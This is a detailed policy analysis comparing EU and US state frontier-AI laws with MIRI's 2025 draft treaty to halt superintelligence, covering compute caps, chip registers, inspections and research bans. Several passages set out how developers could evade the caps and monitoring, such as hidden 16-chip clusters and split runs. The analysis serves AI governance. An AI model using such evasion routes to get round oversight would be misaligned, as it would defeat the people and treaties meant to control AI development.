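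The university's 200 chips, at 50% utilisation, can pass the EU's threshold of 10²³ operations in 12 days. The Act would then apply only if the university supplies the model in Europe as part of a commercial activity, which a free release for researchers may not be. The same chips would need 32 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶, so New York's exemption for academic research makes no difference to this university today. Such an exemption would matter a great deal under a cap of 10²⁴, which the university could reach in about four months. It would also give companies a reason to place their largest runs at universities.

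### Affiliates and joint projects

A law that covers companies based on their size has to stop them from avoiding it by splitting up. The three states count the revenue of every affiliate, which they define as any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. If a company with $50 billion in revenue owned 60% of the start-up, the start-up would become a large frontier developer. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors.

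None of the three laws defines control, so five technology companies could each own a fifth of a laboratory, together supply all its chips and money, and argue that none of them controlled it. New York and Illinois make this easier to detect by requiring a privately held large developer to name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. But a start-up that claims to be small does not have to file this list, so regulators would get it only from companies that had already admitted to being large.

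The states also add affiliates' revenue together without expressly adding their computation. Suppose three companies jointly train one model and each performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, and none of the three has. A court might still hold that they are covered, since the California Legislature directed that the law "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". New York and Illinois cover such a group more clearly because they define a "person" to include a joint venture or any group acting in concert.

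Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that when a consortium places a model on the EU market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but can be the consortium itself. Naming a coordinator in a treaty would give inspectors a clear contact, but the coordinator could be a shell company with no money. It would be safer to ban any contribution to an oversized run and make each participant responsible for the run's total computation. The cloud provider would then need a defence for cases in which a customer had deceived it.

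### Modifying another company's model

Many companies take an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further. The EU treats such a company as a new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not bear every obligation for a small change. Even a company that exceeds the one-third threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

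If the company cannot find out the original total, it uses a third of the ordinary thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same figures.

The one-third rule can leave out very large projects. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it without becoming a provider, although that is almost twice the threshold at which a new model is presumed to carry systemic risk. The rule doesn't exempt the original developer, because the Commission treats everything that developer does to the model after the main training run begins as part of the same model, so the model's compute total keeps growing.

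The state laws include later fine-tuning in a model's total, but they differ on whether the company that does the fine-tuning is covered. Suppose a small company adds 10²⁴ operations to an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶. It appears not to be covered in California and New York, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois definition omits the wording about a developer's own use and covers anyone who trains a frontier model with "computing power that meets the technical specifications", which expressly include the original run. On a literal reading, the small company is a frontier developer in Illinois. Legislators may not have intended this, and no court has yet ruled on it.

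A compute cap could not use the EU's rule. If one company trained an open model with 9 × 10²³ operations and a second company added 2 × 10²³, the total would exceed a cap of 10²⁴, but the addition would fall below the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute. A treaty would have to apply the cap to the combined compute of every company that worked on the model, and require the last company in the chain to check the total before starting. It would also need a separate limit for modifying models that were already above the cap when the treaty took effect, because otherwise even the smallest change to them would be illegal.

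### Renting chips abroad

None of the four laws bases coverage on where the chips are. A laboratory in San Francisco is a frontier developer whether it trains its models in Oregon or in a rented data centre in Malaysia. New York's law, however, covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Coverage under the EU AI Act depends on whether a model reaches the EU market. If a company outside Europe builds a model and another company puts it into a product for European customers, the first company is the provider, unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case the second company takes on the provider's duties.

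The threat of losing market access helps enforce a disclosure law, since few large developers want to lose European customers, but it has little effect on a developer that wants the model for its own use. A treaty would instead need to apply to developers wherever they operate, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad. That rule would still not cover a foreign subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. Drafters could borrow the definition of an affiliate from the US state laws and prohibit a company from letting any firm it controls exceed the cap, wherever that firm is.

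A foreign customer with no owner in a member state is harder to regulate. Cloud providers in member states could refuse to sell such a customer more than a set amount of computation, but they would have to share records, because the customer could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting a run among ten providers. If the chips were in a country outside the treaty, the parties could do little except stop selling chips to that country.

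### Armies and intelligence agencies

None of the laws in the table covers the defence ministry, but the reasons differ. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. If the contractor sells the same system to civilian customers, the Act applies.

New York and Illinois exclude the Pentagon because it is a government body, but they do not exclude its contractors. A private laboratory that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon would still have to report incidents to both states. California's SB 53 does not define "person", but a state cannot normally regulate the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. All three states also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic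 risk.

These exemptions do little harm in a disclosure law, but in a treaty they would exclude some of the projects that rivals fear most and let a laboratory facing a ban continue its work under a defence contract. The MIRI draft's promise not to conduct oversized runs would bind the defence ministry as part of the state, but a government that carried out that promise by extending one of these four laws would exempt its own armed forces. The treaty would need to require national laws that cover public bodies and their contractors on the same terms as private laboratories, and to let inspectors into military data centres under managed access.

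## What the 2025 MIRI draft bans and what it covers

The MIRI draft binds states and makes each one answerable for every person and organisation in its jurisdiction. Its detailed duties apply to training runs, chip clusters, chip factories and research, regardless of a company's revenue or defence contracts. The EU and the three American states start from a definition of the companies their laws cover, which the MIRI draft does not have.

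Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025 and have revised it since. Their colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had just called for a treaty against superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues set out to write one in detail. They think the halt might have to last for decades. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warned that its writers were not policymakers, knew little about international law and were guessing at the numbers. Scher and colleagues also call the numbers in the 2025 draft guesses, and they leave many details to unwritten annexes. In a July 2026 conference version, they maintain that the agreement would work if states adopted it today, but concede that further advances in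 AI could weaken it.

### The ban on superintelligence

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means", and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. It must also stop activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress is needed to reach it. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article defines its ban by purpose, so it applies however little computation a developer uses.

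Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for this in advance, and a positive result would come too late. The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to show that the training run was too large.

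The presumption works for large runs, but it is harsh. A company that used 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train a translation model would count as trying to build superintelligence, and it would have no way under the draft to prove otherwise. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets a developer contest the Act's presumption of systemic risk. The lack of a way to contest the presumption matters because the draft allows states to use force, as a last resort, against attempts to build superintelligence. Giving the company a right to present evidence while the run is paused would add little risk.

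The presumption does not help with small runs, so a state that accused another of breaking Article I with a few dozen chips would have to prove what the developer intended. In practice, Article I would mainly give the parties grounds for adding new limits when someone finds a new route to superintelligence.

### The three training limits

| Limit | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Above this, a developer must report the run in advance and get approval |
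| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Above this, nobody may give an existing model further training |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | Above this, nobody may train a model |

Anyone may train a model using fewer than 10²² operations without telling the authorities. Above that threshold, they must submit a report that includes the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation.

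The draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters as a training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Writing better prompts does not count, because it does not change the parameters. The definition is unclear on whether the computation one model uses to write training data for another counts. The European Commission counts it, and a treaty would need to do the same, since developers could otherwise move a growing share of their computation outside the limit.

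The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion is based on bit length, as in the draft's measure of chip speed, a run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and break the ban. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would also count as 1.2 × 10²⁴, although its 16-bit equivalent is only half that. A developer therefore cannot lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

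The limit of 10²³ operations is mainly for models trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. The drafters accept that no treaty could stop people from using those models, so they try to prevent large improvements instead. The owner of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could add up to a thousandth of that amount. The EU's rule for modified models would let another company add almost a third of the original amount without becoming a provider.

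This limit has two drafting problems. First, it covers new models as well as old ones, so a developer that spent 7 × 10²³ operations on initial training and 2 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning would break the treaty, even though the total was below 10²⁴. Second, it applies to each run, and the treaty has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. Five rounds of further training at 9 × 10²² operations each would total 4.5 × 10²³ without any single round exceeding the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds or argue that all five were a single process, but a cap on the model's running total would be simpler.

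### Why the cap is below existing models

Companies predict the results of larger training runs using "scaling laws", which are formulas, fitted to small experiments, that relate computation to how well a model predicts text. Negotiators cannot use these formulas to decide where to put a cap, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, because nobody knows what level of text prediction corresponds to a dangerous ability. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its cap as a gamble that 10²⁴ operations, with the methods available before the treaty, are too few to produce superintelligence.

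Many existing models are above that cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. A company could reasonably object that the treaty would bar it from training a model weaker than one anybody can download.

The drafters reply that they expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and that by then better algorithms would let a run of 10²⁴ operations produce a more capable model. They also argue that the best models may already be close to dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research unaided. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where a driver who doesn't know how far away the edge is should brake.

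That is a good argument for caution, but it does not show that the cap has to be as low as 10²⁴, because the draft has a second safeguard. Any run above 10²² operations may use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist, which was not in the training article of the earlier version. The list would include only methods that existed before the treaty. If inspectors could enforce it perfectly, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations would produce something like the models that existed when the treaty took effect, and there would be little reason to forbid it. The low cap guards against inspectors missing a new method, or against better training data that nobody recognises as a new method. How much the treaty costs AI companies therefore depends partly on how far governments trust the inspectors.

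The low cap also favours whoever trained large models first. An American or Chinese company could keep selling a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, while a newcomer in India or France could never build an equivalent. Other governments would probably raise this when the United States and China invited them to join.

The draft lets the head of its technical body make exceptions for larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, unless the United States or China objects. It sets no upper limit for these runs and includes no test of whether a model is specialised. A model trained on enough medical papers may also learn to reason about many other subjects, so the exception should at least require inspectors to test for general abilities before the developer may use the model.

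### Why the draft also restricts research

The 2025 MIRI draft assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability each year to a third of what it was the year before, an estimate based on models from 2012 to 2023. Some advances come in jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

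The parties could respond by lowering the limits every year, but this would only work for a few years. If the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s were cut to a third of its previous level each year, it would be about a fifth of one H100 after four years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would then have to register ordinary home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

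The true rate could be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked how the least computation needed to reach a given score changed across models from 2023 to 2025. The requirement fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the analysis combined the results. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

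| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a 10²⁶ model fits under a cap of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 20 times | 18 months |
| 60 times | 13 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three lower estimates, of roughly three to four times a year. The higher figures also measure how quickly developers match an ability someone else has already reached. That is probably easier than reaching it first, since followers can learn from the leader's model, and under a treaty there would be no new leaders to copy. Even so, threefold progress a year is enough to make a fixed cap obsolete within a few years.

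Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs
- methods of training outside monitored sites or evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would class each restricted topic as either "controlled", which researchers could continue to study under supervision, or "prohibited". States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

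This is the most contentious part of the draft because its scope depends on how words like "significantly" and "dramatically" are interpreted. A mathematician might find a faster way to fit weather models, which is a permitted application, and learn only after publishing that the same method improves general-purpose AI by halving the cost of training a language model. Given that risk, a careful university lawyer would advise the whole department to avoid the subject.

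In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. The drafters point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. But the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. Nuclear weapon design was also a specialised subject from the start, whereas universities around the world teach the methods behind AI.

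The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that this case is an exception. They propose that a division of the technical body answer researchers' questions about what the ban covers. They also expect the ban to burden few people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

MIRI's case for restricting some research is strong if the treaty must last for decades. It is weaker for a treaty of two or three years, which could start with a low cap and allow some progress. In either case, Article VIII needs narrower wording before a government could fairly punish anyone for breaking it. A published list of prohibited topics, with penalties only for work done after a topic is listed, would give researchers fair warning. The whitelist could limit the use of some methods that the list misses, because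 a new method is of limited use to a large developer that cannot use it in a large run.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, suggests that most of the gains people credit to algorithms may come from better training data. The draft's definition of AI methods includes data curation, so the whitelist could cover new ways of filtering or generating data. But a company that paid a thousand doctors to write better examples would be using an old method, which would be hard to stop under Article VIII.

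### Getting more from a model after training

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer before it answers. In a project for a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*) tested how far this undermines the draft's limits. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed about fourteen times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁵ to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300). Longer reasoning can therefore make up for some missing training, but the gains shrank as models used more tokens, and eventually stopped. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

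These results suggest that a training cap still limits what a model can do, though the public data are thin and come mostly from science and mathematics tests. Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about a second route, in which a developer has a model reason at length to produce good examples, then trains a new model of similar size on them. The cost of running one standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, so producing such examples is becoming much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether companies were already repeating this process to build better models. If they are, a treaty that left out the computation used to produce data would miss a large part of the work of improving models.

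The four research categories in Article VIII mention training but not longer reasoning, although the drafters' notes make clear that they want to restrict advances in both. The draft also lets people run existing models. The drafters judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That judgement would need to be made again at signing, because every model trained before then would stay legal. If some of those models could do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what the models were working on, which the drafters acknowledge would be more intrusive than monitoring training.

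### Sixteen chips

Article V requires states to put every covered chip cluster in a declared and monitored site. A set of AI chips is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either of two ways:

- its combined speed is above 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second
- its combined memory is above 1,280 gigabytes

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over a network. That speed is faster than home internet connections but ordinary inside a data centre. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would be covered if they were in the same building, but two would not, because they hold exactly 16 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the memory test was added in 2026 to make it harder to train a large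 model in secret on many small clusters.

The number 16 comes from working out how long a hidden cluster would need to reach the training limits. The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in 16-bit, and a utilisation of 50%. The two assumptions cancel out, so each chip performs about 989 trillion useful operations per second:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

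10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years

Both times would double in 16-bit arithmetic. MIRI thinks a two-year run is slow enough to protect the main ban, and that others might notice it.

The drafters do not apply the same calculation to the post-training limit, where the result is more worrying. Nobody has to declare a cluster of sixteen chips, but it could reach the limit of 10²³ operations in 73 days. Somebody could use one to give a downloaded powerful model more training than the treaty allows. This would still be illegal, because the developer must report any run above 10²² operations wherever the chips are, but the authorities would have to rely on its honesty or on an informer to find out. Lowering the cluster threshold to 8 H100s, which the drafters suggest might become necessary, would only increase the time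 needed to 146 days.

A lower threshold would also affect more people and be harder to enforce. A well-funded university laboratory owns about 16 H100s, according to MIRI, and few individuals have that many. MIRI expects authorities to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. It concedes that even the threshold of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. Most owners would probably obey the rule, but a determined cheat might evade it for a while.

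### The register and the owners

Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared sites and send the technical body a register of the chips. The register must list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party must update it at least every 90 days, and must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip stays on the register until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an owner cannot report working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

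An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable for finding the clusters, shown here with the time each size would need to reach 10²⁴ operations:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Authorities find them by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The order makes sense because the largest clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But the last row conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days for every covered cluster. A state that followed the timetable exactly could be in breach of the treaty after day 120. The drafters considered writing staged deadlines into the treaty but worried that these would give states more time to hide chips. It would be better to make owners declare everything by day 120 and give the authorities two years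 to search for those who had not.

Sales records would help with the search, but they are incomplete. The drafters estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An accurate Chinese register would have to include those chips, but their owners might hide them for fear of prosecution or confiscation. An amnesty for smuggled chips declared on time would probably get more of them registered than a threat of punishment.

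Private companies could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay in place under monitoring and continue to run existing models for customers. Owners of smaller clusters, generally those below 1,000 H100-equivalents, would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. In the United States, the government would have to pay compensation if it took over the chips for public use.

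All five of the invented bodies that the EU and state laws treat so differently would have duties under the laws that carried out this draft:

| Body | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Large laboratory with a model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations | May keep selling the model and train it further by up to 10²³; new models limited to 10²⁴ |
| Start-up with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | The same, whatever its revenue |
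| Cloud provider with 500,000 H100s | Must declare its clusters and accept monitoring of how customers use them |
| University with 200 H100s | Must register its chips and probably move them; needs approval for another run of 2 × 10²³ |
| Defence ministry with a model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations | The same training limits as the laboratory, with special rules for monitors |

The university has the most reason to complain, because it would probably lose its machine room and would need permission for work that no current law in New York restricts.

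The draft does not exempt military data centres, even if they use their chips for something other than AI. It lets the technical body rely more on automatic devices at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The drafters recognise that other parties might see this as unfair. Lighter monitoring might also attract secret projects to military bases, where inspectors would see least. Still, covering armies under lighter monitoring is better than excluding them, as the domestic laws do.

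### Chip factories and countries outside the treaty

Article VI would have monitors follow each AI chip from production to installation in a declared cluster, because a register of existing chips would soon be out of date if new ones could leave the factory unrecorded. The monitors would also watch the factories that make the chips' memory and the plants that package and test the chips. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent, because it let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years.

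Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can make new ones for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. China would probably resist the rule on machines, which would give Washington a veto over its imports and turn today's American export controls into a treaty obligation.

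The drafters propose giving Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, the same position it has under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft would need an extra clause for this. As written, it sets a presumption against any sale of chipmaking machines to a buyer outside the parties' territory, which could cut TSMC off from its Dutch supplier. If the parties avoided this by treating Taiwan as part of China, Beijing could claim the right to regulate TSMC's factories.

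Countries that stayed out of the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They would need authorisation to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include those in smartphones. They could still rent AI chips in member countries, where monitors could check their use of the chips. Access to hardware is the draft's main incentive to join, and with both the United States and China as members, outsiders would have few other places to buy it.

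An embargo would not remove the chips that outsiders already have. A country with 10,000 H100s could exceed the cap repeatedly for as long as the chips lasted. The draft provides for sanctions to put pressure on such a country and, if everything else fails, allows the parties to sabotage or bomb the data centre.

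## How the MIRI draft handles inspections, revision and withdrawal

Every party to the MIRI draft belongs to a coalition. Article III sets up an Executive Council to run it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors data centres and classifies research. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. Other parties may join some discussions by invitation. Only Council members have to pay for the regular budget.

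The earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was closer to a UN agency. Each party had one vote in an annual conference, which elected ten of the council's fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council held the other seats. Most council decisions needed a simple majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together.

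The drafters defend the new structure by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and would have an outsized say under any agreement. They also want the technical body to act quickly. They leave open which other states might join the Council. Each new member would make it more representative but also add a veto.

When a decision requires consensus, any disagreement among the members leaves the default in place. This stops a training run if the developer needs permission to start it, but it also keeps inspectors out of a suspected site if they need permission to enter.

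### Approving a training run

After a developer reports a training run above 10²² operations, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing at the training site. They check that the code uses only whitelisted methods, and either can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

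This is the draft's strongest check, because neither government has to trust the other or the technical body. It is also expensive for small projects. A run of 10²² operations costs about $11,000 in chip rental, and flying in two inspectors could cost as much. Stationing inspectors permanently at large data centres would reduce this expense. The technical body can also presume approval for some kinds of run, such as those for medical technology, unless either Council member objects.

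The earlier version treated 30 days without a reply as approval, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The new draft has no deadline. An American inspector could therefore delay a Chinese company's run to help an American competitor, and China could respond in kind. The threat of retaliation might restrain both governments, but a company in India or France would have no inspector to retaliate on its behalf.

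Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they can remember what they read. The whitelist reduces the harm from this because the code should contain no new methods, but a company's training data may still be its most valuable secret.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Under Article VII, parties accept continuous checks on how declared clusters use their chips. The technical body chooses methods from a list that includes inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. The drafters point out that US regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

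The technical body may also limit the connections between groups of chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier draft, explained why this would hinder training more than inference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on several groups of 64 H100s. Each group processes its own share of the data, then sends the others its parameter updates, about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At 50% utilisation, a group can process a million tokens in about two seconds. Sending the updates over a link of one gigabit per second would take another 160 seconds, so the chips would be idle 99% of the time. A group answering customers' questions could send out 100,000 words a second using less than 1% of the same link's capacity.

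Developers could get around the limit by exchanging corrections less often. Scher acknowledges that better methods of distributed training might defeat it, and Article VIII restricts research into those methods for that reason.

Inspectors can also check the operator's records of what the chips did by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the work and comparing the results. If an operator has falsified 2% of the pieces, inspectors who rerun 200 of them have about a 98% chance of catching at least one. But the operator could leave illegal work out of the records, so inspectors also need power readings and a full account of each chip's time.

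Chips that reported their own workloads would be more convenient than having people on site, but they might be owned by a government with the skill to tamper with them. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that developing chips secure enough for this would take two to five years. Until then, according to the draft, monitoring would probably require people on site.

If the technical body decides it cannot verify how a site uses its chips, the owner must switch them off and prove they stay off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the owner and would let the treaty start before every monitoring method was ready. However, a fault in an inspector's equipment could shut down AI services at hospitals and businesses, so the rule would need to allow a short period for repairs.

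A more serious weakness of the rule is that the United States and China could apparently each veto a shutdown of their own data centres, because the technical body decides whether a site is unverifiable. The draft also mentions devices that would let the Council disable chips remotely, but the Council would need the owner's government to agree. The treaty could fix this by making shutdown automatic when a required measurement is missing and allowing no veto until inspectors have restored the measurement.

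### Challenge inspections

Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, the site may be under surveillance, and officials from a party may search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the host and the requesting party, so the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors to avoid last-minute disputes. A party can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

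The 24-hour deadline is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, but it starts only when the Council agrees, which has no deadline for deciding. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the cap in little more than a day. The clause also omits network connections from what officials may watch, which leaves the same gap as the Convention's vehicle log.

The MIRI draft's consensus rule is a bigger problem, because either founding member, the United States or China, could block an inspection of itself. Together, the two could inspect any other party. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. The revision introduced this weakness, since the earlier version of the MIRI draft required only a majority of the fifteen-member council to approve an inspection.

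The MIRI draft has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Both would use their own intelligence services, and the treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. Parties could not interfere with one another's satellites and other sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Together with resident inspectors, these measures would give each country a good view of the other's declared data centres.

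These measures would do less to find a hidden cluster. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in 12 days but draws only about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, no more than many ordinary factories. If American analysts suspected that a Chinese factory held such a cluster, satellite pictures might not show whether they were right, and China could refuse a visit.

The United States would still have some leverage if China refused an inspection. Its inspectors could withhold approval from every monitored training run in China, and it could block China's purchases of chipmaking machines. But these responses might look like breaches or commercial bullying, because the draft does not make refusing an inspection a violation in itself.

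A better rule would take away the accused member's vote. On a Council of two, the accuser would then decide alone whether to inspect, within the limit of 20 inspections a year, much as each side could under New START's quota.

The same problem affects disputes under Article XI. A party must acknowledge another's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the Council can find a violation and then demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. But neither the United States nor China would have to accept such a finding against itself.

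### Researchers and whistleblowers

Hidden research is harder to find than hidden chips, so Article IX also covers the people who might do it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries, track where they work and place auditors inside companies that used to develop AI. Scher counted one or two thousand technical staff at the leading AI companies, and the later draft puts the number at about 5,000, few enough that officials could keep track of many of them.

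A researcher's home government may supervise the interviews. This is meant to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few scientists would reveal a secret government project with an official from that government in the room. Scher calls the plan for verifying the research ban a "kitchen sink approach" and is unsure that it would work. The plan also assumes that humans do most of the research, so interviews would reveal much less once AI systems did it.

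Article X relies heavily on whistleblowers. It protects employees, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and associates who help them or are at risk. Parties may not punish them, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting. Other parties must offer asylum and travel documents to whistleblowers and their families. The draft includes these protections because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, which leaves an informant dependent on domestic law.

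The whistleblower protections would work best in countries that already tolerate leaks. A government running a secret project could stop its scientists from travelling, in which case the offer of asylum abroad would help them little. Scher suggests in a talk that governments might restrict the movement of AI researchers, as they do with intelligence staff, to stop them from helping hostile states. A treaty that both offered asylum and restricted researchers' movement would need a guaranteed way for whistleblowers to leave. The drafters considered paying whistleblowers but left this out because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

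### Changing the rules

| Type of change | What it covers | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change by the Director-General | Training limits, the cluster threshold, the boundaries of restricted research | At once, for 30 days |
| Technical change by the technical body | Definitions, limits and inspection methods | When the technical body adopts it, unless a Council member vetoes it |
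| Amendment by the Council | The articles, their purposes and the governing structure | When all Council members agree |

The Director-General can make an emergency change if waiting would create a security risk. For example, if someone published a method that cut the computation needed for training by a factor of ten, the Director-General could lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations the same day. No other body in the treaties discussed so far can tighten a limit so quickly. The old cap would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved the new one.

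Under this procedure, it is unclear whether a Council member could use its general veto before the 30 days were up, or whether the Director-General could issue the same change again. The draft also does not explain what happens to a run of 5 × 10²³ operations that was legal when it started. The treaty would need to settle these points, because the Director-General might otherwise hesitate to act.

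Technical changes should be more routine. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. But the draft sets no deadline for Council members to veto a change, so a company could not be sure that a new rule would last. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 90 days for objections, and a compute treaty could allow perhaps 14.

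The drafters like the consensus rule because it resists short-term pressure to weaken the limits, but it also makes the limits equally hard to strengthen. Better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. A country that wants looser limits therefore need only veto every cut. Automatic cuts, like those in the original Montreal Protocol, would remove the advantage of blocking changes.

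An amendment takes effect for all parties as soon as the Council members agree to it, even if other parties have not. The Council must tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and must invite them to a review conference every three years. They can also suggest amendments. Under the earlier version, either every party had to accept an amendment or, if its council recommended the change, 90 days had to pass without a rejection.

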